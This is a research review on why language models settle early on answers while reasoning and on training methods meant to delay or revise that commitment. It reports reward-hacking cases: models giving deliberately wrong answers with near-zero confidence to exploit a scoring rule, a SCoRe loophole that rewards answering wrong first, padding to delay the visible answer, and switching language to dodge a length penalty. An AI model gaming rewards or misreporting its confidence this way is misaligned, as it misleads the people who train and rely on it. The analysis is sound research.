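Outcome-based reinforcement learning (RLVR) rewards a correct guess as much as a correct answer the model worked out. Gai and colleagues studied the effects of this in Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 936 from 467, 55 and 524 as (467 + 524) − 55.

In some checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, the reasoning almost disappeared. Asked to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229, one model wrote a single equation, 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406, and stopped. The left side actually equals 504.

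Gai and colleagues then told one of these checkpoints to write out its reasoning. On 100 puzzles, it got 59% right and made 169 reasoning errors, while a checkpoint that had kept writing out its reasoning got 98% right and made two errors. The first checkpoint's confidence also rose less steadily over the chain. These results show that the two checkpoints worked differently. But the first had learned to answer without reasoning, so it was being asked to do something different from what it had practised. Comparing two trained checkpoints also can't show how much early confidence the model had before training.

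To explain when RLVR has this effect, Gai and colleagues propose two factors:

- *Reasoning utility* is how much accuracy a model gains by building up confidence gradually instead of starting out confident. They estimated it by training one model towards each pattern and comparing their accuracy.
- *Reasoning accessibility* is how often the model produces gradual reasoning early in training. They estimated it from the score of an early checkpoint.

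Accessibility matters because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does some of the time. The algorithm in these experiments, GRPO, compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones. If a model reasons gradually in 10% of its attempts, then 43% of these groups of eight will contain no gradual reasoning (0.9 to the eighth power). At 1%, that share rises to 92%, and the model gets few chances to learn that gradual reasoning works better.

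Surprisingly, this predicts that hard problems can make early confidence more common. They need reasoning most, but the model rarely reasons well enough on them to be rewarded for it. Gai and colleagues tested the two factors, utility and accessibility, on four versions of Countdown. Between two versions with similar utility, the one with higher accessibility ended with less early confidence. The other two had similar accessibility, and early confidence ended lower on the one with higher utility. Both results fit the theory, but they are only two comparisons.

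Low accuracy can also look like early confidence on this measure. For Countdown, Gai and colleagues counted forced answers that matched the correct answer, not the model's own final answer. A chain that is wrong throughout therefore scores 0, the same as one that has the right answer from the start. After ordinary RLVR, the model scored −0.276 on an easier version, where it got 79.2% right, and −0.018 on a harder one, where it got 19.1% right. Dividing each score by accuracy, as a rough correction, gives −0.35 and −0.09. The gap is about as large as before, so confidence seems to build up less on the harder version.

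### Does RLVR strengthen or weaken reasoning?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested the same question on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut off each chain after every token and measured p_k, the probability of the model's final answer after k tokens. If the full chain has T tokens, the importance of the reasoning is:

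importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is 0 when they are equal, so the average is low if the answer was about as likely early in the chain as at the end.

Importance fell on 19 of the 40 puzzles during RLVR, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. Yu and colleagues say that an importance close to 0 means the model has in effect decided before it starts to reason. That is fair for values very near 0 but less clear for 0.1. If the probability of an answer jumps from 20% to 90% a third of the way through, importance is about 0.09 (using natural logarithms), even though the model settled on that answer only during the reasoning.

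Fu and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about RLVR. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B for 2,000 steps of RLVR on maths problems, and ran their tests with corrupted reasoning and wrong suggestions before and after training.

| Starting model | Test problems | Influence of reasoning | Influence of a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | MATH500 (maths) | 79.4% → 87.7% | 17.9% → 0.2% |
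| Base | Arithmetic | 26.5% → 89.1% | 91.3% → 38.0% |
| Base | Logic | 38.3% → 41.2% | 45.1% → 5.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | MATH500 (maths) | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → 0% |
| Instruction-tuned | Arithmetic | 70.8% → 83.1% | 6.8% → 14.7% |
| Instruction-tuned | Logic | 45.1% → 37.6% | 6.0% → 1.1% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that RLVR strengthens the causal link from reasoning to answer. The table supports this for the base model, mainly in arithmetic. In the instruction-tuned model, reasoning had less influence on the answer after RLVR in both maths and logic. Fu and colleagues still count this model as improved because four of the six tasks have what they consider an ideal structure, up from one. A task qualifies if the reasoning has a statistically significant effect on the answer and the suggestion doesn't, so most of the improvement came from resisting wrong suggestions. That improvement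 is useful, but it provides little evidence about when the model commits.

Model size can't explain the disagreement, since all three groups mainly used versions of Qwen2.5-3B. Difficulty can't fully explain it either. Reasoning became more important on Countdown in Yu's experiments, while some of Gai's checkpoints stopped reasoning on the same puzzle.

Whether the model can improve without reasoning seems to matter more. Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer directly. On puzzles where reasoning had become both unimportant and too vague for another model to follow, direct answering worked about as well as reasoning or slightly better. On the other puzzles, models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. Fu and colleagues trained on maths word problems, where shortcuts are probably harder to find.

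The model's starting point also matters, as Gai's idea of accessibility would suggest. Reasoning tended to be important after RLVR on the same puzzles where it was important before, though the correlation was only 0.40. Yu and colleagues also repeated RLVR on eight puzzles where reasoning had become unimportant, after first training the model on a few dozen to a few hundred worked solutions from a stronger model. The importance of reasoning after RLVR was then about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the worked solutions, and accuracy was roughly 50% to 63% instead of 30%. The model had been giving quick answers on puzzles where reasoning could help, but it may first have needed to learn how to solve them.

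The findings also conflict partly because the studies measure the role of reasoning differently. Suppose a model settles on £96 for the coat in its first line, then writes out the working and copies the last figure from it as the answer. Fu's method would correctly show that the reasoning matters, because corrupting the working changes the answer. The methods of Yu and Gai would also be correct in showing that it doesn't, because cutting off the working leaves the answer at £96.

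Other work is similarly mixed. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that the reasoning of vision-language models often became less faithful during reinforcement learning, while earlier work on text models found that faithfulness improved at first and then levelled off. So RLVR can cause early commitment where quick answers earn enough reward or where the model can't yet reason well, but the evidence doesn't show that it usually does.

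### Imitating other models

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model when to settle simply by giving it examples to copy. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared three kinds of model on commonsense, law, science and story questions. They checked how often each model's answer after reasoning differed from its answer beforehand:

| Kind of model | Answers that changed |
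|---|---|
| Distilled (trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1) | 65% |
| Instruction-tuned | 25% |
| Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning | 24% |

In the distilled models, the probability of the final answer often jumped near the end of the reasoning. In the instruction-tuned models, it usually changed little, except on hard science questions. The reasoning models changed their answers about as rarely as the instruction-tuned ones, but their changes were more likely to correct a mistake.

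Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest two explanations. The distilled models may have learned useful procedures from the reasoning they copied. They also had no further RLHF, unlike the other two kinds, so they were under less pressure to write reasoning that people like. The second explanation is what we would expect if preference training causes early commitment. But the distilled models differ from the others in both respects, so the comparison can't show which one matters.

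The distilled models were much less certain before they reasoned, which could also explain the 65%. On a question with four options, a first answer picked at random would differ from the final one 75% of the time, however good the reasoning was. Training on long chains of thought may have made these models worse at answering immediately. They would then change more answers without being any more open to revision. The instruction-tuned models often reached similar final accuracy, so the extra changes didn't necessarily give the distilled models an advantage.

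Fu and colleagues tested two of the same models, a distilled and an instruction-tuned version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and found that corrupted reasoning and wrong suggestions affected both about equally. But most of their problems were maths and logic, which both models probably need to reason through. Lewis-Lim and colleagues mostly chose questions where reasoning was known to help little, and a model that doesn't need to reason has more opportunity to settle on an answer early.

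### Limits on length

Developers often want shorter reasoning because every token takes time and money. One method is to subtract a length penalty from the reward during reinforcement learning. If a right answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens lose 0.05, another 1,000 tokens will increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. A model trained this way should learn to stop even when more reasoning would still improve its accuracy slightly.

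A cap on response length can have a similar effect. Gai's maths experiments limited responses to 2,048 tokens. A chain of reasoning that reached the cap before giving an answer would presumably have received no reward, so the cap may cause some of the early confidence that people attribute to outcome rewards.

Shorter reasoning isn't necessarily less honest or less useful. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compared three ways of pressuring models to shorten their reasoning and found that they did not always cause harm. It also describes an earlier experiment in which models learned to avoid a word-count penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Neither experiment measured when the models committed.

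Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, came closer to measuring commitment. They ran models on the same questions with and without instructions to be brief, stopped both runs after the same number of tokens and compared the answers. The comparison shows whether a model told to be brief has a better answer at that point or merely finishes sooner.

With no special instruction, Qwen3-14B got 50.4% of MMLU-Pro questions right without reasoning, and 60.0%, 70.8% and 76.6% with reasoning limits of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. A model that always settled within 512 tokens, even when it had time to continue, would therefore lose a lot of accuracy.

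Carlon and colleagues then asked the model to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer. Across 500 questions with eight pairs of runs each, accuracy at 512 tokens rose by 3.8 points (95% interval 2.1 to 5.6), from 59.7% to 63.5%. At 2,048 tokens the gain was only 1.0 point, and the interval included zero.

Much of the early gain came from more runs finishing in time. With the instruction, the share of runs that had finished with a right answer by 512 tokens rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. But in 62% of the pairs neither run had finished, and in those the instructed run's answer was still right 2.7 points more often. The instruction had evidently also changed the reasoning itself, leading to a good answer sooner. Answering early can therefore be the better policy under a tight token limit, just as deciding hastily can be best for a person when each clue is hard to get.

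Stating the limit as a number had little effect on Qwen3-14B. On graduate-level science questions, the typical length stayed between about 3,700 and 3,900 tokens as the limit in the prompt rose from 512 to 16,384. The model's early answers therefore can't have come from fitting its reasoning to the stated limit.

Carlon and colleagues also compared effort settings in the gpt-oss models. When they stopped high-effort runs at the point where low- or medium-effort runs had finished, the high-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points less accurate. At a fixed limit of 512 tokens, lower effort did better mostly because more of its runs had finished. High effort could be more accurate when it had time to finish.

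The completed lower-effort runs were right more often than high-effort runs stopped at the same point, but they also more often almost ruled out the correct option, which left little room to reconsider a wrong answer. The model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of the lower-effort runs, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the stopped high-effort runs.

Further reasoning often failed to correct an early mistake. When Qwen3-14B had a wrong answer at the cut-off and could continue reasoning at length, it ended with the right answer in 26.5% to 38.2% of cases and kept the same wrong answer in 35.8% to 55.8%. The correction rates overstate the benefit of continuing, because 20.0% to 30.1% of the wrong answers became right when the model wrote its answer immediately. The original answers had been read from the probabilities the model gave to each option.

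### Telling the causes apart

These causes would leave different traces across training stages and conditions:

| Cause of early commitment | What researchers should see |
|---|---|
| Pretraining or scale | It is already present in true base models and changes little with different preference data |
| RLVR | It appears in models trained with RLVR alone, mostly on tasks where they rarely reasoned well at the start |
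| Imitation | It appears after supervised fine-tuning and follows the habits of whoever wrote the examples |
| Length pressure | It grows with the penalty and shrinks when researchers remove the penalty from training |
| A preference for confidence | It appears with preference training, and only when the chosen responses sound more confident than rejected ones of equal length and correctness |

Some of the models needed to test this already exist. The Olmo 3 family that Karouzos and colleagues studied includes several "RL-Zero" versions, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so early commitment in them couldn't come from Olmo's supervised fine-tuning or DPO. *Represented but misread* reports that Apertus 1.5, another open model, went through reinforcement learning before DPO. If commitment moves earlier at the DPO stage in both Apertus and Olmo, the order of the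 stages is a less likely explanation.

Comparing checkpoints alone can't isolate the effect of favouring confidence, because the DPO stage may also favour short answers. Researchers could adapt Itzhak and colleagues' design by training two different SFT models on each of two preference datasets, one that favours confident wording and one that doesn't. If early commitment varies with the dataset, the preference data is the cause, whereas if it varies with the starting model, the cause lies in an earlier stage.

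Researchers would have to repeat each training run several times to test this. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of rewards for faithful reasoning, three runs with the same reward but different random seeds differed from one another more than runs with different rewards did. A published checkpoint normally comes from a single run, so a small difference in how early two checkpoints commit could be due to chance.

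## Training methods that delay commitment or improve revision

If a preference for confident answers makes models settle too early, changing the training reward should make them settle later. Researchers have corrected the reward for stated confidence, rewarded chains of thought that reach the answer late, and trained models to revise. All three approaches have helped somewhat, but only the experiments on chains of thought measured when the answer emerged.

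### Correcting the reward for stated confidence

Leng and colleagues, who found that reward models favour high confidence scores even on bad responses, proposed two corrections for RLHF. *PPO-M* retrains the reward model. From each preference pair it makes four texts: the chosen response with a high confidence score and with a low one, and the rejected response with each. An existing reward model then trains further on this loss:

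loss = −log σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − log σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high))

The first term is small when the chosen response scores higher with high confidence than with low, and the second is small when the rejected response scores higher with low confidence than with high. The method doesn't need reference answers, but the reward model learns to favour confidence in responses that raters prefer, which can be wrong.

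*PPO-C* leaves the reward model alone and changes how training calculates the reward. It removes the confidence score from the response, gets the reward model's score r for the rest, and compares r with a running average of recent scores:

reward = r + 2(r − running average)(confidence − 0.5)

Confidence here runs from 0 to 1. With a running average of 0, the rewards look like this:

| Response | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.2 |
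|---|---|---|
| Good (r = 1) | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Bad (r = −1) | −1.8 | −0.4 |

In this case the formula reduces to 2 × confidence × r. Suppose a response has a 70% chance of scoring 1 and a 30% chance of scoring −1. Its expected score is 0.4, so the expected reward is 0.8 × confidence, which is highest when the model states full confidence rather than 70%. PPO-C therefore encourages a model to claim certainty about any response that is probably better than average, and no confidence in one that is probably worse.

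Both methods improved calibration anyway. The table gives calibration errors for Mistral 7B reasoning step by step. The model in the ordinary RLHF column was also trained on prompts that asked for a confidence score, so it is the fairest comparison.

| Question set | SFT | Ordinary RLHF | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Science | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
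| Common sense | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Accuracy changed little. On school maths, the PPO-M version was right 60% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.34. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence averaged about 94%, still far above its accuracy.

Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M loss to DPO. Further training a Mistral 7B DPO model this way cut its calibration error on school maths from 0.42 to 0.19. As a control, they trained the same starting model further with ordinary DPO on the chosen and rejected responses from the same dataset. This cut the maths error to 0.35. On the science questions, it cut the error from 0.09 to 0.02, compared with 0.06 for the version with the added loss. Ordinary preference training can evidently improve calibration with the right pairs. Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, which may have helped.

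These results don't show when the models settled on their answers, because Leng and colleagues measured only the confidence a model stated after answering. A model could earn the new reward by reasoning exactly as before and stating a different confidence at the end. The reasoning could also have changed, since PPO applies the reward to the whole response, but testing this would require making the models answer before they finished reasoning.

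### Rewards that make honesty pay

A *proper scoring rule* removes the incentive to exaggerate. It is a formula that gives the best expected score to someone who reports their true probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added one to RLVR and called the result RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and its reward is:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

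Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q. The average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p − p². Subtracting this from p, the average value of "correct", leaves:

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is therefore highest when the stated confidence equals p, the probability that the answer is right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average if the stated confidence is 70%, and 0.40 if it is 100%. When the stated confidence is p, the average reward is p², so choosing the answer most likely to be right also increases the reward.

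Without the term for correctness, the model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state zero confidence and receive no penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows that some rules permit it even when right answers earn a bonus. One such rule gives 1 + ln(confidence) for a right answer and ln(1 − confidence) for a wrong one. If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, giving that answer with 30% confidence scores −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence scores about 0. Under this rule, cheating scores higher on average whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

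Tan and colleagues found that models learned to do this selectively on practical datasets when the rule allowed it. The researchers also built rules that resist hacking but penalize overconfidence and underconfidence unequally, and the trained models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both paragraphs from many of them. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets:

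| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question it trained on, but lost about one point of accuracy. In the RLVR row, the model was wrong 37% of the time with a calibration error of 0.37, so its stated confidence must have been near total almost every time. It was trained directly from the base model with rewards for right answers and no preference data, which shows that a model can become this overconfident without raters who like confidence.

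RLCR probably doesn't change when a model commits to an answer. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and then states its confidence, so it could commit in its first line and still accurately report 60% confidence. Responses grew from 92 tokens under RLVR to 249 under RLCR. But when Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the uncertainty analysis, it used only 113 tokens and its calibration error was still 0.09, so the reasoning before the answer had apparently grown very little.

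The model learned to account for other possible answers in its confidence estimates. When Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to one question, the average confidences in the different answers added up to about 1, as they should when only one can be right. On unfamiliar question sets the total was often above 1, so the model still assigned too much confidence to contradictory answers.

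RLCR also changes how much a model gains by reasoning further. If the model accurately reports its probability p of being right, its expected reward is p², compared with p under RLVR. Raising p from 60% to 90% therefore adds 0.45 to the expected reward, while raising it from 10% to 40% adds only 0.15; under RLVR, either improvement adds 0.30. In principle, RLCR thus encourages extra reasoning more than RLVR does where the model is already likely to be right, and less on hard questions, where settling early probably does the most harm. This argument rests only on the formula, and response length is too crude a measure to test it.

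Later work targets the reasoning more directly. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR to train models to reason about a distribution of answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states both during its reasoning and in its final answer. An accurate confidence estimate halfway through has to reflect that the question is still open. However, stated confidence is a poor measure of commitment, and a model might learn to write "40% so far" about an answer it never reconsiders.

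### Progressive confidence shaping

Gai and colleagues act on the reasoning directly during RLVR. They make the model answer ten times at each of six points in a chain of thought and calculate their early-confidence score from the share of correct answers. The table shows the weights and the scores of some possible trajectories.

| | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
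| Weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | |
| Right from the start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradual rise | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.65 |
| Early jump | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Jump halfway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Wrong throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training multiplies this score by a constant and subtracts the result from the chain's *advantage*, which measures how much better the chain did than other attempts at the same problem. With the constant at 1, the chain with the gradual rise gains 0.65 in advantage, while a chain that is correct from the start gains nothing.

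The formula doesn't quite match the method's name. The best trajectory in the table is a sudden jump halfway through, which scores higher than a gradual rise. A chain that settles on a wrong answer in its first line scores 0, the same as one that switches between several wrong answers. A model that decided immediately that the coat costs £100 would lose the reward for a right answer but would get no extra penalty for deciding early.

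The weight at 0% also has less effect than it seems to, because an answer forced before any reasoning depends only on the question. Apart from sampling noise, that answer is the same for every attempt at a problem, so it can't raise one attempt's score above another's. The weight at 100% mostly gives right answers an extra half-point. Only the four weights in between distinguish right answers reached early from those reached late.

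These are the accuracies Gai and colleagues report on a single attempt:

| Model | Problems | RLVR | RLVR with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown, hard | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown, easy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard maths | 32.2% | 35.1% |

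A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (43.3%) at least once in 64 attempts, up from 11 (36.7%).

Hard Countdown is clearly the exception, and the comparison model there had more or less stopped trying different approaches. It solved only 24.0% of puzzles at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 19.1% on a single attempt. With shaping, the model solved 81.2% in 128 attempts. Part of the large gain may therefore come from rescuing a training run that had got stuck.

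Shaping could do this without affecting early commitment. Ordinary RLVR of this kind gets no training signal from a group of attempts that are all wrong. With shaping, a wrong attempt earns partial credit if the right answer appeared late in its reasoning, so those groups can also provide a training signal.

Gai and colleagues tested for this by applying the shaping only to attempts with a right final answer, and accuracy on hard Countdown still rose by 24.0 points. They conclude that punishing premature confidence is enough for a substantial gain. But the shaping usually rewards these attempts. A model seldom knows the answer to a hard puzzle before reasoning, so the trajectory of a typical right attempt rises from near 0 to 1, and shaping increases the attempt's advantage. The test therefore also gave right answers more weight overall. A control with a flat bonus of the same average size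 for every right answer would show how much of the 24 points depends on timing.

Training can make the right answer emerge later in the reasoning. In these experiments, the average score fell from −0.018 to −0.298 on hard Countdown and from −0.276 to −0.444 on the easier version. Dividing by accuracy, as before, still gives a drop, from −0.09 to −0.49 on the hard version and from −0.35 to −0.55 on the easier one. Accuracy went up, and right answers on hard Countdown had flawed reasoning less often, in 9.2% of cases instead of 23.5%.

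Later commitment may not be better in general. Gai and colleagues describe a related method, MRT, which rewards a block of reasoning for how much it improves the answer the model would give immediately. MRT is designed to use a limited number of tokens well, so reaching the right answer early is an advantage. Both methods reward reasoning that improves the answer, but MRT favors early improvement while the other method favors late improvement. The benefit may come from rewarding progress, with the delay a side effect.

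### Training a second attempt

Another approach is to train a model to notice when it has settled on a wrong answer. The best-known early example is SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) and tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model solved a maths problem, then was prompted to correct any errors there might be in its solution. It was not told whether its first answer was right, so it had to check.

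Without special training, the model did much worse when it revised its answers, because it changed far more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of correction, and then SCoRe. The last two columns below are shares of all problems.

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
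|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitating wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The fourth row is a case of freezing. After seeing examples in which a right answer stayed right, the model stopped correcting anything.

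Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second attempt for being right, both attempts improved, but the second didn't improve more than the first, and the model soon learned to keep its first answer most of the time. They point out that a model can earn the same reward on the training problems by correcting a bad first attempt or by making the first attempt as good as possible and then leaving it alone. The second strategy seems easier to learn. Rewarding correct answers can therefore lead to weak revision, even without any preference for confident wording.

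SCoRe blocks that route in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and penalises any departure from the original model's first attempts, so the model can gain only by revising better. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (reward for second attempt − reward for first attempt)

If α is 2, correcting a mistake adds 2 to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts 2, and an attempt that is as right or wrong as the one before it adds nothing. The first stage and the bonus both helped. The second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than the first with the full method, 2.2 points higher without the first stage, and 2.6 points higher without the bonus.

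Kumar and colleagues describe the result as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because the change in accuracy between attempts went from −11.2 points to +4.4. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The 1.2 points slightly understate the improvement in correction, since the SCoRe model had fewer mistakes left to correct. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, compared with 9.5% before. On a set of coding problems, most of the improvement came from corrections, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of all problems, while right answers changed to wrong ones fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

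The maths result is only modestly helpful for a model that commits too early. The model had mainly learned when not to change an answer, and about 85% of its wrong answers were still wrong after revision. The models are also old, and they revised finished answers on request rather than changing course in the middle of a chain of thought.

### Learning when to reject an answer

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why reinforcement learning teaches correction better than imitation does. It separates the skill of producing a candidate answer from the skill of deciding whether to accept it or try again. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce every token of an example. A decision to reject an answer takes up only a few words among hundreds, so the model can imitate the text well while judging answers badly.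 In reinforcement learning, the final result determines the reward for the whole chain of reasoning, so a well-judged rejection gets as much credit as the steps around it. The paper's proof leaves out some features of real training, such as limits on the size of each update.

They tested the idea on multiplication. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on products of four-digit and five-digit numbers, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating examples that contained retries, and then tested it on three-digit numbers times longer and longer ones:

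| Test problems | Imitation with retries | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 5 digits | 94% | 92% |
| 3 × 6 digits | 49% | 90% |
| 3 × 7 digits | 4% | 72% |
| 3 × 8 digits | 1% | 53% |
| 3 × 9 digits | 0% | 34% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning kept rejecting 40% to 60% of its wrong answers even on the hardest problems. The rejection rate of the model trained by imitation fell almost to zero, although its training data included many phrases such as "let me recompute".

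Zhao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning won mainly through better decisions. Their own formula suggests otherwise for some of the problems. Let s be the chance that a candidate answer is right and w the chance that the model rejects a wrong one. If it always accepts right answers and every new attempt has the same chance of success, then:

accuracy = s / (1 − (1 − s)w)

For 3 × 7 digits, an accuracy of 72% with w at 0.5 implies that s is about 56%. The imitating model hardly rejected anything, so its s must have been about 4%. Rejecting wrong answers as often as the other model would have raised its accuracy only to about 8%. Most of the gap on these problems therefore came from better attempts. Rejecting wrong answers added perhaps 16 points to the other model's 56%.

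Kang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by varying the training examples. They collected chains of thought in which the right answer appeared more than six times, and made six versions by cutting the chains at its first through sixth appearance. They trained two models on each version, with the same total number of training tokens. Training on chains cut at the sixth appearance gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on chains cut at the first, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from the reflection that followed. They suggest that repeated checking exposes a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

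Training on examples of successful correction did no better. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training chains that contained a corrected mistake from 0% to 100%. The chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed around 5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 4% for Qwen2.5 7B, so the examples evidently didn't teach the models when to revise an answer.

Reinforcement learning didn't improve reflection much in their comparison either. Two maths models gained 7.7 and 4.6 points on their first answers and only 0.1 and 0.3 points from later reflection. This seems to conflict with SCoRe and the multiplication results, but SCoRe specifically rewarded correction, and the multiplication tests went well beyond the training problems, so there were many more mistakes to catch. When a model can still improve its first attempts, rewarding only the final answer apparently does little to improve its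 revision.

### What the remedies cost

The most obvious drawback of delaying commitment is longer reasoning. In Kang's experiment, the models trained on chains cut at the sixth answer wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem than those trained on chains cut at the first. When Kang and colleagues instead stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it reached a candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens but lost 3.8 points of accuracy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be. Progressive confidence shaping also takes a lot of compute during training, since it requires 60 forced answers for every chain, though each is short.

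Training a model to revise its answers can also lower its accuracy, and the risk grows as the model improves. The SCoRe model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers on maths and changed about 2.3% of its right answers to wrong ones. At 60% accuracy, that is a gain of 4.4 points. If the same rates held for a model with 95% accuracy, it would correct 0.7% of problems and spoil 2.2%, for a loss of 1.5 points. Revision would stop helping at about 86% accuracy. A stronger model would probably judge its answers better, so these rates wouldn't carry over exactly, but revision may well still lower its accuracy.

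The least visible drawback is that a model may learn to show its answer later without deciding on it any later. Suppose a model works out in the first tenth of its reasoning that the coat costs £96 and spends the rest checking. This matches the early jump in the shaping table, which earns 0.5. If the model spends the first half of the chain restating the question and discussing percentages in general, then does the same calculation, it matches the halfway jump and earns 0.9, even though the padding adds nothing to the reasoning. Padding can't explain the gain on hard Countdown, because it wouldn't make more answers right, but it could explain some of the change in timing.

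SCoRe has a similar loophole. With α at 2, two right attempts earn 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 points, while a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If training credits the first attempt with the whole total, a model that can solve the problem scores highest by getting it wrong first. The results show little sign of this. On maths, first attempts were as accurate with the bonus as without it. On the coding problems, first-attempt accuracy was 52.4%, against 53.7% before training, a difference of two problems out of 164.

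Researchers could check for this kind of delay by training a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations, then comparing its predictions with the answers the model gives when its reasoning is cut short. If the probe predicts the final answer from the start but the forced answers stay wrong until halfway through the reasoning, the model probably already encodes the answer but doesn't output it. Researchers could also corrupt the early reasoning, which should not change the answer if that reasoning is padding.

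### Why a remedy doesn't identify the cause

Even if one of these methods made a model commit later, revise when it should and get more answers right, that wouldn't show that preference training had caused the early commitment. Progressive confidence shaping discourages early answers whether they come from pretraining, imitation, RLVR or raters' preferences. In the Countdown experiments, early confidence developed during RLVR, where the reward came from checking equations, not from preferences. RLCR also corrected overconfidence in a model that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

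A remedy's failure wouldn't rule out preference training as the cause of early commitment either. Delaying the answer won't help a model that hasn't learned to solve that kind of problem, even if it answers early because preference training rewarded confidence.

An experiment is much more informative when it changes only the suspected cause. The comparison between PPO-M and ordinary RLHF comes close to this. Both versions of Mistral started from the same SFT model and trained on the same prompts with the same algorithm, and only the reward model's treatment of confidence scores differed. The PPO-M version was better calibrated, which is good evidence that rewarding confidence affects the confidence a model states.

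Forcing early answers from both versions would extend the test to the reasoning. If the PPO-M version settled on an answer later and got more answers right as a result, a reward for confidence would be at least part of the cause of early commitment. If both settled at the same point, the claim would look weaker but wouldn't be refuted, because PPO-M corrects the reward only for numerical scores. The reward model could still penalise words such as "maybe" and "wait", which are more likely to matter within a chain of thought. A fuller test would also remove that penalty, for instance with Fein and colleagues' correction for hedging.
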